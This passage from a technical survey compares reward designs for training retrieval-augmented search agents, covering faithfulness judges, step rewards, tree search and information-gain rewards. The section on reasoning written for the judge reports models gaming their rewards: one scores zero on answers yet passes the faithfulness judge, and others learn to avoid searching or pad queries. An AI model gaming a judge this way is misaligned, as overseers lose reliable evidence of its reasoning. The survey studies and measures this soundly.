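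The measured failure rate also depends on the judge and on what counts as a failure. *SOAR* used GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the reasoning or answer depended on the retrieved text, and reports ungrounded reasoning in 16.1% of trajectories from a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1. The rate was 24.1% when the answer was wrong and 7.6% when it was right. Grounded reasoning and correct answers therefore tend to go together, though this doesn't show that one causes the other.

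Human annotation confirms that models often reach the right answer despite unfaithful reasoning. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had annotators label 2,044 reasoning steps from ten models that had received the relevant documents with each question. On MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, 51.6% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. The researchers chose traces on which three model judges had disagreed, so this figure describes difficult cases, not typical ones.

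### VERITAS

Xu and colleagues' training method, VERITAS, adds the links to Search-R1's reward:

$$R = R_{\mathrm{answer}} + w_{\mathrm{info}} R_{\mathrm{info}} + w_{\mathrm{query}} R_{\mathrm{query}} + w_{\mathrm{final}} R_{\mathrm{final}}$$

$R_{\mathrm{answer}}$ is exact match, and the other terms reward the information-to-thought link (weight 0.05), the thought-to-query link (weight 0) and the thought-to-answer link (weight 0.02). The thought-to-query weight is zero because Search-R1 already did well on that link, and leaving the term out simplified training.

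If each reward runs from 0 to 1, a correct answer that passes both faithfulness checks earns 1.07, a correct answer that fails both earns 1, and a wrong answer that passes both earns 0.07. Faithfulness therefore matters mostly when attempts have equally good answers. As written, the formula also gives a single total for the trajectory, so the agent can't learn from it which thought ignored its documents.

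Claude was too slow and expensive to judge every attempt during training, so Xu and colleagues trained a smaller judge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples of Search-R1's reasoning and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 of them. On the remaining 3,000, the smaller judge matched Claude's label 89.9% of the time, while a second run of Claude matched the first 92.0% of the time. One of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand and agreed with the smaller judge on 91 and with Claude on 85.

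The agent trained with exact match as its only reward for one pass through the data. The faithfulness weights then rose gradually over the next half pass. The table shows averages over seven question sets and includes a version trained with the faithfulness reward from the start.

| Reward | Exact match | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 0.608 | 0.808 |
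| With the information-to-thought reward | 44.7% | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| With the thought-to-answer reward | 43.9% | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| With both | 44.5% | 0.693 | 0.870 |
| With the information-to-thought reward from the start | 43.3% | 0.766 | not reported |

The information-to-thought reward produced nearly all the benefit. The thought-to-answer link improved just as much without a reward of its own. Three repeat runs with the information-to-thought reward averaged between 44.2% and 44.6% exact match, so the small improvement over Search-R1 seems real.

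Xu and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to better answers, but the results for individual question sets don't fit that conclusion well. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match rose from 38.1% to 42.3% while the information-to-thought score hardly changed, from 0.349 to 0.354. On Natural Questions, the score rose from 0.762 to 0.933 while exact match rose only from 48.2% to 48.6%. The reward may have improved accuracy in some other way, such as by changing how the agent searched.

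As the last row of the table shows, rewarding faithfulness from the start produced the most faithful reasoning, but accuracy was 1.4 points lower than when the reward was added later. Xu and colleagues think the early reward stopped the agent from trying different strategies, and their training records show that its behaviour became less varied. Raising either weight above 0.05 also lowered accuracy. The agent rewarded from the start was still as accurate as Search-R1 and considerably more faithful by this measure, so the trade-off could be worthwhile for a user who needs to check the reasoning.

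### CRAFT and the cost to accuracy

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, tested the trade-off without a search engine. Their method, CRAFT, gives the model a fixed set of documents, including the ones it needs and some irrelevant ones. The model writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons from them and then answers.

CRAFT trains the model with GRPO and adds four rewards with equal weight. Three come from simple rules:

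- The format reward is 1 if all the parts are present and in order.
- The answer reward is 1 for an exact match.
- The citation reward is 1 if the model lists exactly the right documents, 0.5 if it lists some of them, and 0 if it lists none.

The fourth reward comes from a judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed documents, makes claims those documents support, and leads to the answer. The reward is the share of these four yes-or-no checks that the reasoning passes.

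One question asked for the average income in the home country of the creator of the series *MacGruder and Loud*. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly identified Aaron Spelling, but then confused him with someone else and concluded that the creator was English. It still gave the American figure, $59,039, which was correct. Exact match gives this response full marks, but the response failed all four of the judge's checks. After training, the model identified Spelling, recognized that he was American, gave the same figure, and passed all four checks.

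To find out what the judge adds, Liu and colleagues also trained the model with only the rule-based rewards. In the table, "faithful" is the share of responses the judge rated consistent overall.

| 7B model | MuSiQue, exact match | MuSiQue, faithful | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, faithful | 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match | 2WikiMultiHopQA, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8% | 58.5% | 56.5% | 83.3% | 57.9% | 76.9% |
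| Trained without the judge | 51.5% | 82.0% | 62.5% | 94.8% | 76.5% | 94.7% |
| Trained with the judge | 53.1% | 83.9% | 64.1% | 96.3% | 78.2% | 96.8% |

Faithfulness rewards need not hurt accuracy, according to the paper. The judge's reward raised both accuracy and faithfulness on all three question sets, including with three simpler response layouts. The average gain was 1.75 points in exact match and 1.89 in faithfulness.

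However, most of the improvement in faithfulness came without the judge, and the citation reward explains only part of that improvement. With a layout that has no plan or citation list, training on format and answers alone raised faithfulness from 76.5% to 81.7% on MuSiQue and from 86.7% to 91.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, though it fell slightly on HotpotQA. This training probably helped because the documents always contained the evidence, so following them was the most reliable way to get the answer right. Search agents often lack such evidence.

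Too much weight on faithfulness can still reduce accuracy. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes an agent that answers medical questions from retrieved sources, trained with different weights on a faithfulness reward. Without this reward, its accuracy was 74.6% and its evidence score was 58.7. At a weight of 0.5, these rose to 75.1% and 82.6. At a weight of 1, the evidence score rose to 86.2, but accuracy fell to 74.1% because the agent had started to hedge. The differences in accuracy are only about a point, much smaller than the gains in evidence score.

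### Grading all the reasoning, a summary or none

Both methods require access to the model's reasoning during training. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three choices of what to grade when a model writes long answers: all of the reasoning, only the final answer, or a summary that the model writes after it finishes reasoning. A judge splits the graded text into single claims and checks each one, and the model earns the main reward only if every claim is supported.

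Grading all the reasoning improved results on a test that supplies a reference document but made them worse on LongFact, where the model must answer from memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may treat tentative steps as final claims. Suppose a model writes, "The director might be Steven Spielberg. No, the page says Peter Jackson." The judge could count the first sentence as a false claim and withhold the reward for the whole attempt, even though the model immediately corrected itself.

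They didn't measure how often this happened, but under an all-or-nothing rule, even rare cases would often make long reasoning fail. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of passing, a final answer with five claims passes 90% of the time, but reasoning with 50 claims passes only 36% of the time. VERITAS is less exposed to this problem because its judge gives one verdict on a whole thought, so a correction within that thought can count in its favour.

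Wang and colleagues chose to grade summaries, which takes less work and avoids penalizing abandoned ideas. But their main results don't show a clear advantage over grading only the answer. For one model, MiMo-7B, grading summaries raised the share of fully supported answers on LongFact from 43.0% to 51.5% but lowered it from 21.2% to 10.0% on FactScore, a test of biographical facts. For the other, Qwen3-4B, the two methods differed by no more than about three points on all three tests. Trained models also made fewer claims per answer, and a refusal counted as fully supported, so part of the improvement over the untrained models came from saying less.

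### When memory is right and the document is wrong

A faithfulness reward could penalize a correct reasoning step because the retrieved evidence contradicts it. In the earlier example, where a page wrongly gives Peter Jackson's birthplace as Australia, the agent might correctly write that the page must be mistaken because he was born in New Zealand.

Whether the agent loses reward depends on what the judge checks. It would probably pass under VERITAS, because it considers the page in its thought. It would fail CRAFT's check that the documents support its claims. Pham and colleagues' labelling rules also count using outside knowledge as unfaithful.

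The answer reward limits the damage. Under VERITAS, a correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.07. Under CRAFT, a correct answer that failed all four of the judge's checks would earn the same combined answer and judge reward as a wrong answer that passed them all. But the answer reward protects a good step only if the final answer is right. If the agent correctly rejects a false page on the first hop and then fails on the second, it gets no answer reward, and the faithfulness reward can discourage that correct rejection.

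A better solution may be to let the agent indicate when it is relying on memory. SOAR's agent lists recalled facts separately from documents and declares which of the two it used. It receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.2 for correct formatting, and another 0.1 if its answer matches the source it declared.

This distinguishes using memory from misstating a fact's source. When asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed, Search-R1 retrieved three passages that didn't name the city. It then gave the correct answer, Paris, but wrote that it knew this from the search results. An agent trained with SOAR could list Paris among its recalled facts, declare memory as its source and earn the full reward.

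SOAR reduced ungrounded reasoning in the 3-billion-parameter agent from 16.1% to 4.1% of trajectories. Listing the two sources separately lowered the rate to 6.8%, and the reward for matching them accounted for the remaining reduction. Some of the drop may come from how grounding was measured. SOAR's recalled facts appear in the same block of text as the documents, so the judge could count an answer from memory as grounded, which it couldn't do for Search-R1. Average exact match on four multi-hop question sets also rose, from 29.4% to 31.9% with the separate lists and to 33.3% when the reward was added.

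The developers also replaced good documents with misleading ones for 5% of the training questions, choosing questions the model could answer from memory. Average accuracy then fell by 1.9 points for SOAR and 3.9 for Search-R1, which shows that SOAR copes better with some bad training data. The experiment didn't test whether the trained agent can reject a false document when answering a new question, and neither did the VERITAS and CRAFT experiments. A judge like Ma and colleagues' TRM, which scores correctness separately from faithfulness, could in principle reward the agent for rejecting a false document, but only if the judge itself had the correct fact.

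### Reasoning written for the judge

Models can also learn to write reasoning that a judge approves of without getting better at answering questions. The smallest CRAFT model, with half a billion parameters, is an extreme case. After training with two of the simpler layouts, it scored 0% exact match on all three question sets, yet the judge rated 84% to 92% of its responses faithful. The same model reached 24% to 37% exact match when training rewarded only the format and the answer.

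Low faithfulness scores can be just as misleading. With another layout, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 53.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but the judge found only 7.3% of its responses faithful. Fewer than one in ten responses had the required format, so the low score probably reflects missing parts more than bad reasoning.

It's therefore important to check a trained model with something other than the judge that trained it. CRAFT and VERITAS each used their training judge to measure the improvement in faithfulness. For CRAFT, two annotators also examined 500 MuSiQue responses from the trained 7-billion-parameter model, and the judge agreed with the human labels on 93% of the checks. On whether the documents supported the reasoning, the judge passed 25 responses that the humans failed and failed 17 that they passed. This is good evidence that the larger model hadn't just learned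 to fool the judge. The human check for VERITAS is less informative about this because it used reasoning from Search-R1, which had never been trained against that judge.

Even a perfect reader can't tell from the text whether the written reasoning produced the answer. A model could choose "New Zealand" from memory and then write an argument from Jackson's biography, and all three links would hold. Liu and colleagues accept this limit and say their measure describes the written text, not the model's internal computation. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that reward models can favour explanations that sound plausible over ones that reflect how the model reached its answer.

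*Why2Speak* (2026) tested a more direct approach with a model that decides whether to act or abstain. The reward was higher when the model's decisions depended more on its written reasoning, measured by altering that reasoning. Training with this reward didn't make the reasoning more faithful than training for accuracy alone, and it didn't even increase the dependence it rewarded. One explanation is that a model can earn the reward by depending on the presence of reasoning, regardless of its content. Such a reward would need to control for content, for example by also testing the model with meaningless filler in place of the reasoning.

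## Step rewards worked out from final answers

VERITAS and CRAFT both need a judge to read the agent's reasoning. Another approach gives a step a high reward if attempts that continue from it usually reach the right answer, regardless of the step's content. Training then needs a reference answer for each question but no labels for individual steps.

Such rewards could give credit for a lot of useful searching. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) counts the search tokens in a training run of Search-R1, up to the first search in each attempt that returned the answer. Between 38% and 51% of those tokens came from attempts that then gave a wrong answer, so the final-answer reward counted against them.

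### Continuing from a step

The method comes from mathematics, where, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) recounts, several teams had a model finish a partial solution many times and counted the successes. With $K$ continuations from a partial trajectory $s$, the estimated value is

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

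where $a_k$ is the final answer of continuation $k$, $a^*$ is the reference answer, and the term in the sum is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent could start on the Fellowship question by searching for either the film's director or the novel's author. It continues four times from each search. Three continuations from the director search end in "New Zealand", but only one from the author search does. The two searches therefore have values of 0.75 and 0.25, and the director search gets the higher reward.

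*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this the soft estimate. The hard estimate gives a step a score of 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, so both searches would get 1.

Four continuations give only a rough estimate. If both searches really led to the right answer half the time, chance alone would produce a gap this large 29% of the time. With 16 continuations from each, that figure falls below 1%, but the agent has to do four times as much work.

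*ReARTeR* (2025) describes an early use of these values in retrieval, to train a reward model. Its developers dropped questions whose continuations all succeeded or all failed, because those questions give no evidence of which step was better.

### ReasonRAG

ReasonRAG, the method that Zhang and colleagues built for their comparison of process and outcome rewards, adds a preference for short trajectories:

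$$Q = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\, \alpha^{n_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the F1 score of continuation $i$'s answer, $n_i$ is the total number of steps in that trajectory, and $\alpha$ is at most 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a right answer after three steps counts as 0.73 and one after five steps counts as 0.59.

The possible steps form a tree with the question at its root. Each branch is a search query, a piece of evidence extracted from the documents, or an answer. An algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search decides which branch to extend by picking the step $s_i$ with the highest

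$$Q(s_i) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j N(s_j)}}{1 + N(s_i)}$$

where $N$ counts earlier visits, the sum covers the alternatives at that point, and $c$ sets how much the algorithm favours steps it has rarely tried. After each extension, it updates the values of all the steps on the path back to the root.

Running full continuations for every new step was too slow, so Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the reference answer and had it score the unfinished reasoning. ReasonRAG's values therefore depend partly on that model's judgment, which can differ a lot from a value based on continuations. For example, one question was which of two films, *Il Coraggio* and *Shark Monroe*, had the director who died later. The model gave 15 out of 100 to an unfinished attempt that had correctly identified the director of *Il Coraggio*, partly because the attempt did not yet cover the other film. A complete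 attempt that began with the same query and evidence scored 88, so continuations from that first step would probably have given it a much higher value than 15.

Zhang and colleagues made training data by running GPT-4o as the agent on 9,000 questions from PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each preference pair consists of two possible next steps from the same point, and the step with the higher value is preferred. After removing duplicates and near-ties, they had 13,289 pairs from 4,603 questions, a dataset they call RAG-ProGuide. About 25% of the pairs concern queries, 32% evidence and 43% answers.

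They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. Both steps in a pair follow the same question and earlier steps, so training changes the probabilities of the two steps being compared without rewarding or penalizing the earlier ones.

### What else could explain ReasonRAG's lead

ReasonRAG averaged 34.4% exact match over five question sets, compared with 32.8% for Search-R1, which was trained on 90,000 questions. ReasonRAG scored higher on four of the sets but lower on MuSiQue (12.8% against 14.6%).

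Zhang and colleagues also trained their own agent in other ways, which makes for a fairer comparison:

| Training | Questions | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred steps | 5,000 | 23.9% |
| Final-answer reward | 5,000 | 21.3% |
| Final-answer reward | 10,000 | 32.0% |
| ReasonRAG | 5,000 | 34.4% |

With the same number of questions, the agent trained with step rewards scores 13 points higher than the one trained on final answers. But the agent trained on 5,000 final answers ended up slightly worse than the untrained one, so its training had barely begun to work. Doubling the number of questions closed most of the gap. The experiment is good evidence that step rewards need fewer questions, but weak evidence that they lead to a better agent in the end.

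Several other differences could also have helped ReasonRAG:

- GPT-4o wrote the steps in its training data, while Search-R1 learned only from its own attempts. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on the preferred steps raised the average by only 1.9 points.
- Its training questions came from three of the five test collections. Search-R1 had trained on only one of the five, HotpotQA.
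- Zhang and colleagues added passages from those three collections to the Wikipedia documents and used a different retriever. Their scores for Search-R1 match the ones Jin and colleagues published on four of the five sets, so those scores may come from the original search system.

The result also didn't carry over to a newer model. TREEPS-RAG reproduced it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but with Qwen3-8B, ReasonRAG averaged 32.9% on the five sets, compared with 43.4% for Search-R1 trained with GRPO. Given ReasonRAG's opening prompt, Qwen3-8B answered nearly 80% of PopQA questions without searching, compared with about 3% for the older model. A fixed set of pairs written by GPT-4o did not fully correct this tendency.

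### TREEPS-RAG

TREEPS-RAG grows new trees from the current model's own steps throughout training, so it doesn't need stored examples. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from ReasonRAG's, define a step's value as the share of trajectories through it that end in a right answer. They check answers by exact match, without a judge.

A complete tree would quickly grow too large, so the method limits each layer to about eight new steps. The agent writes eight possible first steps and keeps at most two that search. It then writes four continuations of each, keeps at most two searches under each parent, and so on for up to four layers. The tree contains about 32 steps, the same as eight ordinary attempts of four steps each.

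The method chooses which searches to keep by comparing the passages they return. If two searches return three passages each and share two of the four distinct passages, their similarity is 0.5. The method groups similar searches and keeps one from each group, so that the agent doesn't use its budget on near-copies. Finally, it picks eight complete trajectories at random for training.

The advantage of a step $n$ compares its value with the average for the question and with the value of the step before it:

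$$A(n) = \frac{2V(n) - V(\mathrm{root}) - V(\mathrm{parent})}{\sqrt{L(n)}}$$

$L(n)$ is the number of final answers below the step. Dividing by its square root gives less weight to early steps, which can appear in several of the chosen trajectories.

In the example above, the two searches have values of 0.75 and 0.25, and the root has a value of 0.5. With four answers below each search, the director search has an advantage of (1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/2 = +0.25, and the author search has −0.25. If the one failed continuation of the director search reads about the wrong Peter Jackson and answers "Australia", that last step has an advantage of 0 − 0.5 − 0.75 = −1.25. The good first step therefore has a positive advantage and the bad last step a negative one, whereas GRPO gave both −1 in the earlier four-attempt example.

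The table shows average exact match over seven question sets.

| Model | Search-R1 with GRPO | TREEPS-RAG | Same data and budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 44.9% | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 49.0% | no |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.7% | 49.1% | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.0% | 48.7% | yes |

The two matched comparisons, with gains of 1.4 and 1.7 points, are a better guide to what the method adds than the rows that use Search-R1's published scores.

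To test the effect of the step values separately, Zhang and colleagues kept the tree for Qwen3-4B-Instruct but gave every step in a trajectory the same advantage. The average fell from 49.1% to 46.7%, with more than a third of the drop coming from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions. Randomly choosing which searches to keep lowered the average further, to 45.8%. A larger tree raised the average only from 49.1% to 49.5%, probably because the extra continuations made the values less noisy but added no training trajectories.

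### Rewarding a rise in confidence

Continuations take time to generate. A cheaper signal is the model's own probability of the right answer, which a program can read after every turn without generating any text. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, reward each turn for the rise in that probability:

$$r_t = \ell_t - \ell_{t-1}, \qquad \ell_t = \frac{1}{|a^*|} \log \pi(a^* \mid q, o_{\le t})$$

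Here $|a^*|$ is the length of the reference answer in tokens, $q$ is the question, and $o_{\le t}$ is everything in the trajectory up to turn $t$.

Suppose the typical token probability of "New Zealand" is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 once the agent has found that Peter Jackson directed the film, and 0.9 once it has retrieved his biography. The reward is log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for the first turn and log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for the second. If the second search had returned the wrong Peter Jackson and lowered the probability to 0.1, the second reward would have been −1.61. These rewards can differ between attempts even when every final answer is wrong, a case in which final-answer rewards give GRPO no training signal.

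Wang and colleagues trained agents that used Google search and measured average F1 on seven question sets:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The two rewards work much better together, especially for the smaller model, which more often fails on every attempt. Computing the gains added less than 0.02% to the training time.

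A turn's total credit also includes the gains of all later turns and the final-answer reward. This lets a first hop earn credit even if it doesn't yet point to the answer, such as finding the director's name when the model doesn't know where he was born. But it can make useful and failed steps harder to tell apart. One question asks for the birthday of a German noblewoman's mother, and the agent's three searches had gains of −0.39, +0.45 and +0.78. Wang and colleagues describe the first search as a failure that their method penalizes. Yet before normalization, the totals from these gains are 0.84, 1.23 and 0.78, so the failed search gets slightly more credit than the one that found the birthday.

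Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, try to measure the contribution of the search alone. They compare the probability of the right answer given the retrieved documents with its average probability given documents from unrelated questions, and apply the resulting reward, called the gain, only to the query's tokens. A necessary search for the father of modern experimental psychology had a gain of 1.72. A search for the capital of France had a gain of 0.13, because the model already knew the answer. A sensible search for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed had a gain of −0.24, because the page also mentioned 1887 and made the model less sure of the right answer, 1889.

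To avoid penalizing such searches, Liang and colleagues ignore gains between −0.5 and 0.5 and multiply those below −0.5 by 0.1. With these adjustments, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.0% exact match, compared with 40.3% without the information-gain reward. When they did not shrink negative gains, the agent learned to avoid searching and the average fell to 39.1%. In another version, each query token earned the full bonus, so the agent wrote needlessly long queries.

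Some related methods base the reward on the confidence of a model other than the one being trained. *CIGPO* (2026) uses a frozen reference model, so the measure stays fixed during training, and *TIPS*, by Xie and colleagues, uses a separate teacher model. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain in a tree search to determine which branches get more continuations.

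### When a lucky step scores well

All these rewards depend on the final answer, so they can still favour a lucky shortcut such as the search for filming locations. If all four continuations from that search answer "New Zealand", its value is 1, compared with 0.75 for the director search. ReasonRAG also gives shorter trajectories higher rewards, which would widen the gap because the shortcut skips a hop.

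Information gain has the same weakness. If the page raises the probability of "New Zealand" from 0.2 to 0.8, the search gets a reward of 1.39, more than the 0.92 for finding the director. Comparing the page with random documents doesn't help either, because most of them wouldn't mention New Zealand.

More continuations make the estimate more precise, but they don't remove this bias. The standard error of a value is

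$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1 - V)}{K}}$$

If the filming search leads to the right answer 80% of the time, the standard error is 0.20 with four continuations and 0.04 with 100. More continuations bring the estimate closer to 0.8, but it still doesn't measure whether the page supports the answer. *SCAN* (2025) makes a similar point about labels in mathematics, which measure the potential of the model that writes the continuations. A weak model can give a sound step a low value because it usually makes a mistake later. A poor step can also get a high value because, as *PiCA* (2026) notes, a model can correct itself afterwards and still succeed.

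Xie and colleagues use potential-based shaping, in which step rewards are changes in a score that cancel out over a whole trajectory. This guarantees that the step rewards don't change which strategy is best, so an agent can't gain by collecting them for their own sake. But a shortcut that earns the most from final answers alone also remains the best strategy after shaping.

Lucky steps seem common enough to matter. In the Search-R1 run described at the start of this section, 33% to 40% of the tokens that received positive credit belonged to redundant searches or to attempts whose answers weren't grounded in what the agent had found. In mathematics, the annotators for *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found faulty steps in a substantial share of solutions with correct answers.

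Some evidence suggests that step rewards reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues took questions that both their agent and one trained with GRPO had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work them out from the reasoning alone. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Gemini succeeded on 92.0% of their agent's traces and 89.0% of the GRPO agent's. On MuSiQue, the figures were 83.0% and 76.1%. Their agent's reasoning therefore indicated the answer more clearly, but a trace with a weak inference, such as "the film was shot in New Zealand, so the director was probably born there", could also pass this test.

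TREEPS-RAG reports a test in which its agent and Search-R1 each continued from the other's failed attempts, and the TREEPS-RAG agent recovered more often. That is a useful skill, but the test again used exact match to decide what counted as a recovery.

A reward tied to one reference answer can also penalize a sound step. One HotpotQA question is just "Who is the author of Childhood?", and the reference answer is Leo Tolstoy. Wang and colleagues' agent found a book of that title by Nathalie Sarraute, who is also a valid answer, but the turn had a gain of −0.81. Wang and colleagues consider such ambiguous questions the main reason their agent did worse than the GRPO agent on 3.6% of test questions.

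*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) partly addresses the problem of lucky steps. Its reward measures the probability of the right answer given only the question and the retrieved documents, leaving out the agent's thoughts and queries, so an agent can't raise its reward by guessing "New Zealand" in its reasoning. But the page about filming locations is a retrieved document, so the search that found it would still score well. The next section covers PRO-Step, another approach to the problem.

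## Step rewards from reference steps and trained judges

Rewards based on final answers can favour a search for filming locations over a search for the director, because the page on filming locations makes "New Zealand" a likely answer. Ranking the two searches correctly requires information about the steps themselves. Some methods get this information from a reference, such as the documents needed to answer the question or a plan for answering it. Others train a model to judge each step.

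### A bonus for finding the answer's text

The cheapest reference is the text of the answer. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested a bonus for retrieving it. The group includes developers of Search-R1. For an attempt in the correct format, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_f + \lambda_r & \text{if it is wrong but a retrieved passage contains the right one} \\ \lambda_f & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

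The constant $\lambda_f$, which rewards correct formatting, was 0.2 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The retrieval bonus $\lambda_r$ was 0.1. The table shows average exact match over seven question sets.

| Model and training method | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| 3B, GRPO | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| 7B, PPO | 43.4% | 41.9% |
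| 7B, GRPO | 42.0% | 41.0% |

The bonus lowered the average in three of the four settings. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, where help with intermediate steps should matter most, it lowered scores in all four settings. Larger bonuses did more harm. Jin and colleagues conclude that the agent already learns to write good queries from the final-answer reward.

The compared runs differ only in the bonus, so this result is strong evidence against it. The result is weaker evidence against rewards that score each search separately, because the bonus is a crude step reward. It goes to the whole attempt, so it can't show which search was useful, and it goes only to wrong answers, which narrows the reward gap between right and wrong answers. A page on filming locations would earn it by mentioning New Zealand, while a page that names Peter Jackson as the director might not.

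### StepSearch and the documents a question needs

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, reward each search for the new useful information it brings, minus repetition:

$$r_t = G_t - P_t, \qquad G_t = \frac{(b_{1,t} - b_{1,t-1}) + \cdots + (b_{n,t} - b_{n,t-1})}{n}$$

The method needs a list of the $n$ documents that answer the question's parts. For document $i$, $b_{i,t}$ is its highest similarity to any passage retrieved by the end of search $t$, with $b_{i,0} = 0$. The similarity measure compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight. The gain $G_t$ is the average increase in $b_{i,t}$ from search $t$ across the $n$ documents. The penalty $P_t$ is the share of passages in search $t$ that the agent had already retrieved.

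For the Fellowship question, the reference documents would be the film's page and Jackson's biography. Suppose the first search finds the film's page, with a similarity of 0.9 to the first reference document and 0.2 to the second. The search's gain is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. If the next search finds the biography and raises the second similarity to 0.9, its gain is (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35. A first search that found the page on filming locations, with similarities of 0.4 and 0.2, would gain only 0.30, no matter how often that page led to the right answer.

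The gains from all the searches add up to the average of the best similarities, which can't exceed 1, so the agent can't increase its total gain indefinitely by searching more. The total penalty has no limit. If one of the three passages from the second search had already appeared, the penalty of 0.33 would cancel nearly all of that search's gain.

StepSearch also rewards the wording of the queries. GPT-4o wrote reference queries for each sub-question, and Wang and colleagues kept those that returned valid results from at least half of the search engines they tried. The final reward is the answer's F1 plus a multiple of

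$$r_{\mathrm{key}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_{j,t}\ F_1(q_t, k_{ij})$$

where $M$ is the number of sub-questions, $q_t$ is the agent's query at search $t$, and $k_{ij}$ is reference query $j$ for sub-question $i$. A good query in unusual words therefore earns less than one that resembles GPT-4o's.

With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, StepSearch scored 17.4% exact match on MuSiQue, compared with 12.0% for Search-R1. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step reward, because StepSearch trained on 19,000 MuSiQue questions and Search-R1 trained on none. But StepSearch also led on HotpotQA, by 34.5% to 30.4%, even though only Search-R1 had trained on that collection, so different training questions can't easily explain the whole lead.

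### LeTS and successful attempts as the reference

Few question sets come with reference documents. In place of these documents, *LeTS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses successful attempts at the same question, so it needs only the reference answer and a record of what each search returned.

In a successful attempt, each search earns more if it differs from the earlier ones:

$$r_j = 1 - \max_{t<j} \frac{|d_j \cap d_t|}{|d_j \cup d_t|}$$

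where $d_j$ is the set of passages from search $j$. In a failed attempt, a search earns more if its passages overlap with those of a search in a successful attempt. An algorithm pairs the searches in the two attempts so that the total overlap is as large as possible. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare with and this reward drops out.

These scores then adjust the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage $A$:

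$$A_j = \big(1 + \lambda\, \mathrm{sgn}(A)\, \hat{r}_j\big) A$$

Here $\hat{r}_j$ is the search's score after normalization within the attempt, $\mathrm{sgn}(A)$ is the sign of the advantage, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. In the earlier four-attempt example, attempt C found the director and then read about the wrong Peter Jackson. If its first search matches attempt A's exactly and its second doesn't match at all, the normalized scores are +1 and −1. C's advantage of −1 becomes −0.9 for the first search and −1.1 for the second, so training still penalizes the good search, but slightly less. If the lucky attempt B were the only success in its group, the method would reward failed attempts for finding the filming page.

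The table shows what each reward added on MuSiQue with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Reward | Exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 22.2% | 3.21 |
| With the penalty for repetition | 22.2% | 2.71 |
| With the reward for matching successes | 22.7% | 2.59 |
| With both | 23.2% | 2.21 |

The main benefit is fewer searches. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.6 points over ReSearch on four multi-hop sets, but most of it comes from Bamboogle, where the gain of 8.8 points amounts to 11 questions. The average gain on the other three sets is 0.5 points.

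### R3-RAG and ratings of relevance

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *R3-RAG*, have a language model rate the documents from each search for relevance to the question, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The step reward is

$$r_j = \lambda_T \cdot \mathrm{Rel}(q, d_j)$$

where the factor $\lambda_T$ is positive if the attempt's final answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The purpose is to keep the final answer as the main goal. But with a factor of −1, finding a highly relevant page in a failed attempt costs 0.9, while finding a nearly irrelevant one costs 0.1. The reward therefore pushes in the wrong direction for attempts like C, whose good first search most needed credit.

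A document's relevance to the whole question is also only a rough guide to its usefulness for later hops. A model that sees only the question and the document could give a low rating to a biography of Jackson that contains the answer but doesn't mention the film.

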